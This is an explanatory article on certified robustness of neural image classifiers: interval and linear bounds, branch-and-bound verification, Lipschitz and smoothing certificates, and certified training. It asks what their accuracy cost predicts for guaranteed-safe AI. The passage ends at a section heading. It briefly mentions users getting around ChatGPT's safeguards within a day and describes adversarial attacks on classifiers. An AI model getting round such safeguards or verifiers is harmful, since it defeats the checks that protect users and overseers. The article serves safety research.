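# Accuracy Lost to Certification in Neural Networks, and What It Predicts for Guaranteed-Safe AI

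## What is being compared, and why might one predict the other?

A certified image classifier is a neural network that labels pictures and whose makers can prove, for many of the pictures it receives, that no small change to the pixels can alter the label. Researchers have built such networks since about 2017, and the networks have always been less accurate than ordinary ones. Guaranteed-safe AI, a proposal set out under that name in 2024, would let an AI system act only after a verifier, a procedure that tries to prove a stated property, had shown that the action meets a written definition of safety. Nobody has yet built such a system for general-purpose AI, so nobody can measure how much useful work would be lost to the guarantee. Certified classifiers might serve as a forecast because they provide a decade of measurements on a smaller problem of a similar kind.

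### Adversarial examples and the perturbation ball

Around 2013, Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade a trained classifier by adding a calculated disturbance to its input. Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues on ten years of certifiable networks, recounts both findings. Szegedy's group used the term "adversarial example" for a disturbed image that a person cannot tell from the original but the network misclassifies. Such disturbances take little computation to find but seldom occur by chance, so ordinary testing rarely reveals them.

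Any claim of robustness to small changes needs a definition of "small". Researchers choose a distance and a radius ε, and call the set of all inputs within ε of a given picture its perturbation ball. Under the ℓ∞ distance, the ball contains every picture in which no pixel value has changed by more than ε. Under ℓ2, it contains every picture within Euclidean distance ε, so the more one pixel changes, the less the others can. A classifier f is robust at a picture x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the ball around x.

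Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, and a common radius is 8/255, which lets each value move up or down by as many as eight steps. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, so its ball holds up to 17^3,072 pictures. That number has nearly 3,800 digits, and no computer can check that many pictures one at a time.

An attack searches the ball for a picture that changes the label. If it finds one, the network is not robust there, but if it finds none, a better attack may still succeed. Stronger attacks have repeatedly defeated defences that had looked sound. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) cites two of these, defensive distillation and training against an early one-step attack.

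A proof has to cover the whole ball at once. Kolter and Wong (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, did this by computing an over-approximation, a larger, simpler set that contains everything the network could produce from the ball. If every point in this set gives the right label, so does every picture in the ball. The method catches every adversarial example within the radius, but it may also flag pictures that no small change could have flipped. Verification researchers call a verifier sound if it never certifies a false statement. A verifier that achieves soundness by over-approximation also fails to certify some true statements.

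### Three accuracies and what lies between them

Suppose a laboratory tests a certifiable network on 100 pictures. The network labels 80 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy is 80%. The laboratory then runs a standard set of attacks inside the ball around each picture, and 68 of the 80 keep their correct label, so the attack-tested accuracy is 68%. For 65 of those 68, a verifier proves that every picture in the ball gets the correct label, so the certified accuracy is 65%.

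*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) notes that attack-tested accuracy can never fall below certified accuracy, because no attack succeeds where a sound proof exists. The share of pictures on which the network is both right and truly robust is between 65% and 68%, and only further work on the three unsettled pictures would determine the exact figure. A certificate by itself shows only that an answer will not change within the ball, and Brau and colleagues stress that a network can be confidently wrong throughout it. Certified accuracy excludes these stable mistakes, which testers can identify because they know the true labels.

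An ordinary model, meaning one trained for accuracy alone, might label 95 of the same 100 pictures correctly. The drop from 95 to 65 then splits into three parts:

ordinary clean accuracy − certified accuracy = accuracy cost + (clean accuracy − attack-tested accuracy) + proof gap

The accuracy cost is the ordinary model's clean accuracy minus the certifiable model's, here 95 − 80 = 15 percentage points. The middle part is the certifiable model's clean accuracy minus its attack-tested accuracy, 80 − 68 = 12 points. The proof gap is its attack-tested accuracy minus its certified accuracy, 68 − 65 = 3 points. The equation always holds because the inner terms cancel, but its parts have different causes.

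The accuracy loss affects every user, including those nobody attacks, because it consists of mistakes on unaltered pictures. It may come from training for the proof or from training for robustness, since networks trained to resist attacks without any proof also lose accuracy. The middle part counts pictures for which an attack has found a counterexample. No sound verifier could certify those pictures, and at common radii an ordinary model would usually lose nearly all its correct answers to the same attacks. A better verifier for the same network could shrink only the proof gap. This gap is an upper estimate of how many pictures are robust but unproved, because an untried attack might still succeed on some of the pictures it counts.

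Someone who quotes only the total loses these distinctions. A second imaginary network can have the same total as the first:

| Out of 100 pictures | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model correct | 95 | 95 |
| Certifiable model correct | 80 | 93 |
| Still correct after attacks | 68 | 90 |
| Proved | 65 | 65 |
| Accuracy cost | 15 | 2 |
| Clean minus attack-tested | 12 | 3 |
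| Proof gap | 3 | 25 |
| Total | 30 | 30 |

The first network is a much worse classifier than the ordinary model, and a perfect verifier would recover at most three of its 30 lost points. The second is almost as good as the ordinary model and is hard to fool. Its main shortfall is missing proofs, and tighter or faster verification might recover up to 25 points.

In real networks the parts can move in opposite directions. Melis and colleagues took a network that had undergone adversarial training (training on the worst disturbed pictures an attack can find) and used it as the teacher for a second network of the same design. They trained the student with certified training, in which the training objective includes a computed bound on the worst-case error. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, at a radius of 2/255, the student's clean accuracy was 9.5 points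 below the teacher's, but its certified accuracy was 65%, compared with about zero for the teacher. (The verifier failed on each of the first ten pictures it tried with the teacher.) The total loss was therefore much smaller for the student, even though it lost more clean accuracy.

Brau and colleagues point out that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network may withstand every small disturbance without anyone being able to prove it. With a linear classifier, which compares weighted sums of pixel values, anyone can compute exactly how far a picture is from the point where its label flips, even when that distance is too small to be useful.

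### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined guaranteed-safe AI, the other side of the comparison. Szegedy, whose group had named adversarial examples, is one of its seventeen authors. As with classifiers, the motive for seeking guarantees is that tests can find failures but cannot rule them out. The paper gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

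They define a guaranteed-safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. It must also represent its own uncertainty, including uncertainty that nobody can assign probabilities to. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier checks the system, or one of its outputs, against the specification relative to the world model, and returns a proof, a bound on the probability of failure or a comparable assurance.

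A classifier's certificate needs no world model because it concerns only inputs and outputs. It guarantees that the label stays the same for every input in the ball. Dalrymple and colleagues want to verify claims about outcomes, for instance that an action will not lead to a person being harmed. Verifying such a claim also requires a world model, which describes how the output affects the world.

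The definition also calls for a world model that covers all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, "if feasible", conservatively over-approximates them. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the definition, explains the idea in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* (2025). A model may give only an upper limit of 50 for a temperature, which can be correct without being exact. In her example from biology, one could guarantee that a virus cannot infect people by comparing each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and approving the virus only if no pairing would let it in. Ammann concedes that this rule would also exclude some helpful gene therapies. A beneficial therapy that fails the check resembles a robust picture that the verifier cannot prove, because in both cases a conservative method rejects something that was fine.

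When a system refuses an action, it has to do something else instead. Dalrymple and colleagues call for a trustworthy backup, since you can't simply switch off the controller of a moving car. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study one concrete form of refusal, which would use a bound on the probability of harm to reject dangerous actions.

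Dalrymple and colleagues hope to achieve all this "while remaining competitive with AI systems without such guarantees". They recognise that developers have a reason to skip a safety measure that burdens them with a "safety tax". They answer that the burden would be spread over time, because checking each new system should take little extra work once good specifications and verification methods exist. That is a reasonable reply about labour and computing, but it doesn't address the kind of loss that the classifiers suggest, in which a system gives up useful behaviour because its verifier cannot approve it. Nobody has yet tested on advanced AI whether systems with such guarantees can remain competitive. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) included guaranteed safety by design among the research directions in *The Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda from a conference with more than 100 participants,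 but they judged that current models and methods could not support strong assurances about frontier systems.

### The argument from precedent

No one seems to have published a step-by-step argument from certified classifiers to how much performance guaranteed-safe AI would lose. The closest is a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, in which the computer security specialist Nicholas Carlini presents his own field's history as a "cautionary tale". In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library, is also pessimistic, but for different reasons. Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small language model is far too large for verification tools, and that a world model only moves the difficulty, because someone must then show that it matches reality.

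A reconstruction of the argument from precedent needs five premises:

1. Certified image classifiers lose a large amount of accuracy compared with ordinary ones, and a decade of research has not removed the loss.
2. The demand for proof causes the loss. Verifiers reason with over-approximations, which leave true statements unproved, and training a network to suit a verifier makes it a worse classifier.
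3. Guaranteed-safe AI makes the same demand, since its verifier must cover every possibility in an over-approximated set before it approves an action.
4. Over-approximations will be at least as loose for actions in the world as for pixels in a ball, because the possibilities are more varied and harder to describe.
5. Each safe action that the verifier cannot approve costs the system useful work, because the system must fall back on a default.

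Conclusion: guaranteed-safe AI will be much less useful than AI without guarantees, and will not stay competitive with it.

The accuracy lost to certification can be measured, but part of the recorded loss may reflect the target researchers chose. According to *Adaptive Certified Training* (2023), they mostly pursued high certified accuracy at a few large radii and accepted lower clean accuracy in exchange.

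It is harder to tell whether proof causes the loss. The three-part split matters here because a total that includes accuracy lost to robustness overstates the accuracy lost to certification. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) also raises a theoretical objection. It argues that, under mild assumptions about the data, a perfectly accurate and robust function with bounded sensitivity to its input always exists, and that such functions can be certified efficiently. If that is right, the loss is not inevitable in principle, though this doesn't mean anyone knows how to train a network to become such a function.

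Ammann's reply to Hatfield-Dodds bears on the third premise. She largely agrees that the weights of large models are intractable, but says the guarantees concern the formal world model instead. Dalrymple and colleagues also leave open how developers produce the AI inside the system. If nobody has to retrain that AI to suit a verifier, the accuracy loss may have no counterpart, and the forecast would have to rest on something like the proof gap.

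The sharpest disagreement is over how loose the over-approximations would be. Researchers call a bound vacuous if it is true but too loose to inform a decision, such as "the probability of harm is at most 1". In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that non-vacuous over-approximations are feasible "risible". Ammann limits the proposal to domains that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and does not think it promising for chatbots. The fourth premise could therefore be true for chatbots even if it is false for power grids.

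The accuracy figures may be a poor guide to how much is lost when a verifier refuses a plan. A test picture has only one correct label, and if the verifier cannot prove that label, the picture does not count toward the accuracy figure. A system that acts can often propose a different plan, and the verifier may approve one that does the job nearly as well.

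## How can a neural network be proved robust, and where do the bounds become loose?

The second premise of the argument from precedent is that certification reduces accuracy because of over-approximation. To judge that premise, we need to know where over-approximation enters the calculation.

An image classifier gives each label a score and outputs the label with the highest one. To certify a picture, a verifier tries to show, for each rival label, that the correct label's score minus the rival's stays positive for every picture in the perturbation ball. This difference is called the margin. Finding the smallest margin exactly usually takes too much computation, so most verifiers compute a lower bound on it instead. If the bound is positive for every rival, the classifier is proved robust on that ball, but it may still be robust if a bound is negative.

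Researchers have three main ways to get such a guarantee. They can follow ranges of values through the network layer by layer, limit how fast the scores can change as the picture changes, or have the network label many copies of the picture with random noise added and count which label comes up most often.

### Interval arithmetic

Most networks in this literature alternate between two operations. An affine layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, sums the results and adds a constant. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces any negative result with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

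The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, replaces every number in this calculation with a range. Each pixel value starts with a range from ε below its original value to ε above it. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each layer's ranges by their midpoints μ and half-widths r. An affine layer with weights W and constants b turns these into

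new μ = Wμ + b

new r = |W|r

where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed. The minus signs go because the worst case for an output pushes each input to whichever end of its range does the most damage. The ReLU step is simpler. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier applies it to the two ends of each range. After the last layer, the verifier takes the lowest possible score for the correct label and subtracts the highest possible score for the rival. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

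Each range is sound, but the method bounds every neuron separately, so it allows combinations of values that no single picture can produce. A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show this. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

h1 = ReLU(x + 1)

h2 = ReLU(x + 2)

Suppose we want to prove that h2 is always larger than h1. The range of x + 1 is [0, 2] and the range of x + 2 is [1, 3]. Neither contains a negative number, so the ReLUs leave both unchanged. Subtracting the ranges puts h2 − h1 between 1 − 2 = −1 and 3 − 0 = 3. The lower bound is negative, so the proof fails, even though h2 − h1 equals 1 for every x in the range. The bound of −1 combines h2 = 1, which happens only at x = −1, with h1 = 2, which happens only at x = 1.

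The error compounds in a deep network because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. Gowal and colleagues remove one source of error by merging the last affine layer with the subtraction of the rival score from the correct score. Suppose a neuron h lies between 1 and 2, the correct score is 3h and the rival score is 2h. Bounding the scores separately gives a worst margin of 3 − 4 = −1. Subtracting first gives a margin of h, which is at least 1. Merging does not tighten the bounds in earlier layers, and Gowal and colleagues concede that the bounds can be quite weak for networks in general. Even so, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) write in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the best current methods for training certifiable networks rely on these loose intervals.

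### Linear bounds

The failure in the example came from putting in the range of x too early. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a method called CROWN that waits until the end. For each neuron it finds two linear functions of the neuron's input, one that never exceeds the neuron's output and one that never falls below it. It then works backwards from the margin, replacing each neuron with whichever of the two functions gives a safe bound, until only the pixel values remain. The result has the form

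margin ≥ a·x + c

for some list of coefficients a and constant c. Finding the minimum of a linear function over a ball takes one line of arithmetic. For an ℓ∞ ball around a picture x₀, it is a·x₀ + c minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

In the example, the ranges [0, 2] and [1, 3] show that neither ReLU receives a negative number, so both neurons are exactly linear, with h1 = x + 1 and h2 = x + 2. Subtracting gives h2 − h1 = (x + 2) − (x + 1) = 1. Because x cancels before its range is substituted, the bound is exact and the proof succeeds.

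The bounds become loose at unstable ReLUs, whose inputs can be either positive or negative over the ball. A ReLU that is always on or always off over the ball adds no error of this kind. If the input z of an unstable ReLU ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, its graph bends at zero, so no straight line can match it. CROWN uses the line joining the two ends of the graph, u(z − l)/(u − l), as the upper bound and a line αz as the lower bound. Any slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower bound, and α-CROWN adjusts these slopes to find the tightest bounds.

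Widening the input of the same small network to the range from −3 to 1 makes both ReLUs unstable. The true difference h2 − h1 is now 0 when x is below −2, rises to 1 as x goes from −2 to −1, and stays at 1 after that. So h2 is never smaller than h1, and the task is to prove it. The input of h1 ranges from −2 to 2, which makes its upper line (x + 3)/2. The lower line for h2 is α(x + 2). Together they give

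h2 − h1 ≥ α(x + 2) − (x + 3)/2

With α = 1/2, the right-hand side is −1/2 for every x. With α = 1 its minimum is −1, and with α = 0 it is −2, the same bound that plain intervals give. No slope does better than −1/2, so the method cannot prove the statement, even though it is true. It fails because of the gap between the ReLU and the line above it. At x = −1, the real value of h1 is 0, but the upper line allows it to be 1.

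A linear-programming solver, which minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints, can use two lower lines at once, since a ReLU's output is at least 0 and at least z. Together with the upper line, they form a triangle around the ReLU's bend. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2021) describes this triangle relaxation as fairly tight, but slow on large networks and hard to run on graphics processors. In the widened example it still gives a bound of −1/2. Even the best relaxation that handles one neuron at a time has proven limits.

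The linear method's main advantage was speed. Zhang and colleagues certified a radius for a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. They contrast this with Reluplex, an exact verifier from 2017 that could take several hours on a network with 300 neurons. Their certified radii were also up to 26% larger than those of an earlier linear method that required the upper and lower lines to be parallel.

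### Splitting into cases

An exact verifier removes the looseness by considering the two sides of each bend separately. In the widened example, it can split on the sign of x + 1. If x + 1 is at least 0, then x lies between −1 and 1, which is the original problem, where the difference is exactly 1. If x + 1 is negative, then h1 = 0, and h2 cannot be negative because it is the output of a ReLU. The two cases cover every input, so a single split proves that h2 is never smaller than h1, which no choice of slope could prove.

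Verifiers automate this with a search called branch and bound. The program computes a linear bound for the whole ball. If the bound is not positive, it picks an unstable ReLU, splits the problem into two cases and bounds each of them. It drops any case whose bound is positive and splits the others again. Once it has split every unstable ReLU, each remaining case is linear and can be solved exactly. A verifier is called complete if it can settle every question this way given enough time. The number of cases can double with each unstable ReLU, so 50 of them can produce more than 10¹⁵ cases. Tighter bounds save time by letting the program drop cases earlier.

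In the small example, which has one input, a split shortens the range of x. But with many inputs, a condition such as x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 cuts diagonally through the ball, and CROWN on its own would still compute a bound for the whole ball. Wang and colleagues solved this by adding an adjustable number β for each split. Suppose a case requires z ≥ 0. For any β ≥ 0, "margin − βz" is no larger than the margin throughout that case, so its minimum over the whole ball is a valid lower bound for the case. The program then adjusts β to raise the bound. On a common set of CIFAR-10 problems, their method was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with a linear-programming solver.

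The combined tool, α,β-CROWN, remains the strongest general verifier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took first place, ahead of twelve other tools. The same report shows that exact verification is still far from routine. To prepare one set of test problems, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers that had undergone certified training, using 10,000 pictures for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. It failed to settle 2,994 of the 60,000 cases. The unsettled share was between 1.3% and 6.6% for five of the networks and 14.3% for a wide CIFAR-10 network. Kaulen then selected 60 problems of varied difficulty, including 18 that had timed out, and the winning entry settled 38 of the 60 in the competition.

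These were convolutional networks, a standard design for images that applies the same small filter at every position. Transformers, the design behind current language models, are harder to bound because they contain more kinds of nonlinear operation. The competition's image transformers have only two or three layers because the team that proposed them shrank them to make verification manageable.

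A certificate also depends on the software that produced it. Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one wrong answer or missing counterexample from eight of the thirteen tools. α,β-CROWN had one such failure and solved 3,164 problems, while an unfinished new tool had 955 failures. Rounding is a subtler problem. Many verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, but a computer running it rounds at every step, so the label of a picture very close to the boundary between two labels can change with the hardware or the order of the additions. The organisers would eventually like to require tools to output proofs when they report that a property holds.

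### How hard is an exact answer?

Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Here the solution would be a counterexample, which can be checked by running the network once. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

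The connection runs through 3-SAT, a problem in logic. Its input is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or", and the question is whether some assignment of values makes every clause true. One can turn such a list into a network. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. The clause "p or q or not r" becomes the neuron

ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r))

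which equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true, as long as the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. Two more ReLUs per variable can detect an input that lies strictly in between, since ReLU(p) − 2·ReLU(p − ½) is zero only at 0 and 1. The verifier is then asked to rule out any input for which all these neurons report no fault. Such an input exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that settled every network quickly would settle every formula quickly too. Ladner and colleagues use networks of this kind, built from formulas with known answers, to catch verifiers that make mistakes.

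Proving a network safe means showing that no counterexample exists, which puts the problem in coNP, the counterpart of NP. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the problem is coNP-hard even for a network with one hidden layer and one output, so keeping networks shallow does not avoid the worst case.

These results show that no algorithm can settle every case in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size) unless P = NP, which is still an open question. They do not show that verification needs exponential time. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that Reluplex may consider a number of cases exponential in the number of ReLUs, but this applies to one algorithm. Stronger claims about the problem itself used to rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT with n variables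 takes time exponential in n. An OpenAI model refuted this hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time, as Aaronson (2026) describes it, grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), slightly more slowly than any true exponential.

One of the results that lost its support is in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), which had used the hypothesis to argue that known verification algorithms are close to the best possible for networks with few layers and few inputs.

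The refutation does not help verifiers in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the refutation paper's own settings that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a formula of that size.

Worst-case results are a poor guide to how hard real networks are to verify. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers' original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem. But these networks have only five inputs, while even a small photograph requires thousands.

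### Lipschitz bounds

The methods above run a new calculation for every picture. A Lipschitz bound replaces most of that calculation with a single number for the whole network. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by any distance moves its output by at most L times that distance. Distances here are Euclidean, so the certificate covers an ℓ2 ball.

The certificate follows in two steps. Let M be the margin between the highest score and the runner-up, and let a disturbance move the picture by a distance d. The list of scores then moves by at most L·d. A move of that length reduces the margin most if it lowers the top score and raises the runner-up by equal amounts. Each then changes by L·d/√2, so the margin shrinks by √2·L·d. The label cannot change while this is less than M, which gives

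certified radius = M/(√2·L)

If L is known, only the margin M remains to be measured, which takes one run of the network on the picture. With a margin of 0.5, the radius is about 0.354 when L = 1 and about 0.011 when L = 32. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the larger radius covers a change of 1.6/255 in every value of a 32-by-32 colour photograph at once. The smaller radius covers a change of about a twentieth of 1/255 in every value.

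*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives a short proof that the Lipschitz constant of two functions applied in sequence is at most the product of their constants. Five layers that can each double a distance are therefore enough to give a bound of 2⁵ = 32. This bound is valid, but it assumes that each layer stretches distances most in exactly the direction that the previous layer stretched them.

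Real layers rarely line up so badly. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return positive inputs unchanged, so their true constant is 1. The certified radius is therefore a quarter of what the true constant would give. Halving all the weights lowers each layer's constant to 1, but it also shrinks the scores and the margin to a quarter of their size, so the certified radius stays the same.

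The remedy is to build the network from layers that never stretch distances and shrink them as little as possible. Orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input, preserve every distance and so have a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. ReLU also has a constant of 1. A network made from such layers has L = 1 at any depth, and the product of the layers' constants is then much closer to the network's true constant.

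Brau and colleagues describe several ways to keep the weights orthogonal during training. The simplest adds a penalty for departing from orthogonality, but this makes the weights only approximately orthogonal, so the strict guarantee is lost. Another computes the weights from unrestricted numbers with a formula that always gives an orthogonal result. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, instead move the weights along the set of orthogonal matrices at each training step. They use an approximation that takes little computation for most steps and correct the accumulated error after each pass through the training data. Their networks reached between one and two billion adjustable parameters, while most earlier systems of this type had at most 32 million.

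Some looseness remains even when L is exact. L is set by the steepest place in the whole space of possible pictures, and the scores may change much more slowly around the picture in question. Brau and colleagues point out that the certificate then understates the distance to the nearest picture with a different label. Overstating the constant makes the certificate looser still. Luo and colleagues found that published work had given the sigmoid, a smooth alternative to ReLU, a constant of 1 when the exact figure is 1/4. A certificate computed with the larger constant is still valid, but each layer of sigmoids would have made it four times smaller than necessary.

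The method does not work for standard transformers. Their attention layers multiply the input by weights computed from that same input, so their sensitivity has no upper limit. Researchers have designed substitutes with bounded sensitivity, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no information about the network's internals. It turns any classifier into a new one, which runs the original on many copies of the image, each with fresh Gaussian noise added to every pixel value, and outputs the most common label. The certificate applies to this new classifier, and the original network may be as fragile as before.

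Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label A, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up B. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so that Φ(1.28) ≈ 0.9 means that a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 about 90% of the time. Φ⁻¹ reverses this. The certified ℓ2 radius is

radius = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

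With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, this is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The formula comes from working out how much an attacker could change the vote by moving the picture a distance d. The whole cloud of noisy copies also moves by d, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. A loses the most votes if a flat boundary, at right angles to the direction of movement, separates the copies labelled A from the rest. Its share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). By the same reasoning, the share for B rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). Setting the two shares equal and solving for d gives the radius. In the worked example, a movement of 0.64 could bring both labels to 50%, and any smaller movement leaves A ahead.

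The bound is exact for a classifier with that flat boundary, so nobody can prove a larger radius from pA and pB, the only information about the network that the certificate uses. A real network's boundary is usually less favourable to the attacker, and the vote may stay the same well beyond the certified radius.

Those probabilities also have to come from sampling. If A wins 9,000 votes out of 10,000, the true pA might be slightly below 0.9. A statistician who wants 99.9% confidence would use a lower limit of about 0.89, which reduces the radius from 0.64 to about 0.61. The cost is steeper for pictures on which the network hardly ever errs. The following figures assume the same noise and confidence, and a unanimous vote for A:

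| Noisy copies, all labelled A | pA is at least | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 2.17 |

Increasing the number of copies from 10,000 to a million multiplies the computing time by 100 and adds about a third to the radius. No finite number of copies can show that pA is exactly 1. The voting classifier needs many runs of the network even to give an answer without a certificate, whereas a network built from 1-Lipschitz layers gives both an answer and a certificate in one run.

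The guarantee is also probabilistic, because the random sample of noise used to estimate pA can be misleading. At 99.9% confidence, the sampling will produce too large a radius for at most about one picture in 1,000. When the estimate of pA is sound, the majority label holds for every picture inside the radius, including any that an attacker chooses.

A larger σ increases the radius if pA and pB stay the same, but more noise also makes the picture harder to recognise. On a scale from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.5 typically changes every pixel value by about 128 of its 255 steps, which already hides most fine detail. If doubling the noise to σ = 1 lowered pA from 0.9 to 0.7 and raised pB from 0.1 to 0.3, the certified radius would fall from 0.64 to 0.52.

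## Why does training for a proof lower accuracy?

A verifier can usually prove very little about an ordinary network, and hardly more about one trained to withstand attacks. Researchers who want certificates therefore build the verifier's bounds into training, which makes the network easier to verify. Much of the accuracy loss comes from this step.

### Bounding the worst case from below and from above

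Training adjusts a network's weights θ to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly on its training pictures. The usual loss is cross-entropy. With one rival label and a margin of m, it equals ln(1 + e^(−m)), which is close to zero when the correct label wins easily and large when it loses badly. To make a network robust, researchers would like to use the highest loss anywhere in the perturbation ball:

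minimise over θ the average, over training pictures x with labels y, of [ the maximum of L(f(x′), y) over all x′ in the ball around x ]

Computing the inner maximum is as hard as exact verification, and training would require it for every picture on every pass through the data. Practical methods replace it with a quantity that takes less computation.

Adversarial training computes the loss on the worst picture an attack can find. The attack takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and returns to the ball if a step leaves it. Another picture in the ball may be worse, so this loss is a lower bound on the true maximum loss over the ball. Certified training instead computes a lower bound on each margin and puts those bounds into the loss formula. Since a smaller margin means a larger loss, the result is an upper bound on the true maximum.

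Suppose the smallest margin in the ball is 0.8, an attack finds a picture with a margin of 1, and interval arithmetic guarantees only that the margin is at least −1. The three losses are then

0.31 (attack) ≤ 0.37 (true worst case) ≤ 1.31 (intervals)

Training can reduce the lower figure by making the attack fail, even if the worst case stays as bad as before. The upper figure is safer to minimise, because the true loss cannot exceed it. But it can fall either because the network becomes more robust or because it becomes easier to bound. Here 0.94 of the 1.31 comes from looseness in the bound, so simplifying the network can lower the upper figure more than making it more robust can.

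### What intervals reward

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, worked out what "easier to bound" means for intervals. Intervals bound each neuron separately, so they miss cancellation between neurons, as in the earlier example of h2 − h1. For two linear layers with weights W₁ and W₂, the exact half-width of the output is |W₂W₁|ε, while intervals give |W₂||W₁|ε. The second expression takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices, so positive and negative terms cannot cancel.

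A linear network's interval bounds are exact only if, for each input and each output, every path between them has the same sign. If none of the weights is zero, a two-layer linear network cannot compute both the sum and the difference of two inputs and still have exact interval bounds. With d inputs and d outputs, the designer can freely choose only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the combined map, or 19 of 100 when d is 10.

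Mao and colleagues call the ratio of the exact half-width to the interval half-width the network's propagation tightness, which is 1 when the intervals are exact. They trained the same small network architecture on CIFAR-10 in different ways and measured tightness around the test images. At a radius of 2/255, adversarial training gave a tightness of 0.001, so the intervals were about 1,000 times too wide. Interval training raised tightness to 0.803 but lowered clean accuracy from 81.2% to 63.0%. Across the five methods they compared, higher tightness went with lower clean accuracy.

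The effect is also visible in individual neurons. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) used interval bounds to check which ReLUs were always on or always off over the ball. The bounds left 65.5% of ReLUs undetermined in an adversarially trained network but only 1.2% in an interval-trained one, where 73.2% were off throughout the ball. A ReLU that stays off is easy to bound, but it contributes nothing to the decision on that picture.

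Networks trained with interval bounds have trouble fitting even their own training pictures. Mao and colleagues trained such networks with 3 to 13 layers and measured the share of training pictures that interval bounds could certify. This share peaked at seven layers and then fell, even though extra layers should help a network fit its training data. Widening the layers kept raising the share, but by less each time. With random initial weights, the tightness of the bounds falls exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width, so a deep network has to give up more of its flexibility to become easy to bound.

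### Interval training and its gradual start

The original recipe, from Gowal and colleagues, combines the loss on the unaltered picture with the interval loss:

loss = κ·L(unaltered picture) + (1 − κ)·L(intervals over the ball)

During training, the weight κ falls from 1 to 0.5 or 0, while the radius used in the bound grows from zero to its target ε. According to Kaulen and colleagues, this growth took hundreds of passes through the training data in the original method, but later work shortened it with better initial network weights and additional penalties.

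The gradual start is necessary because intervals widen quickly. Müller and colleagues found that most linear and convolutional layers multiplied the width by 10 to 100. Three layers that each multiply it by 10 would turn a half-width of 8/255 into about 31, if the ReLUs between them did not shrink it. At the full radius, a new network would have a huge loss that had almost nothing to do with its answers. A small initial radius lets the network learn to classify before it has to keep its intervals narrow.

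### SABR and MTL-IBP

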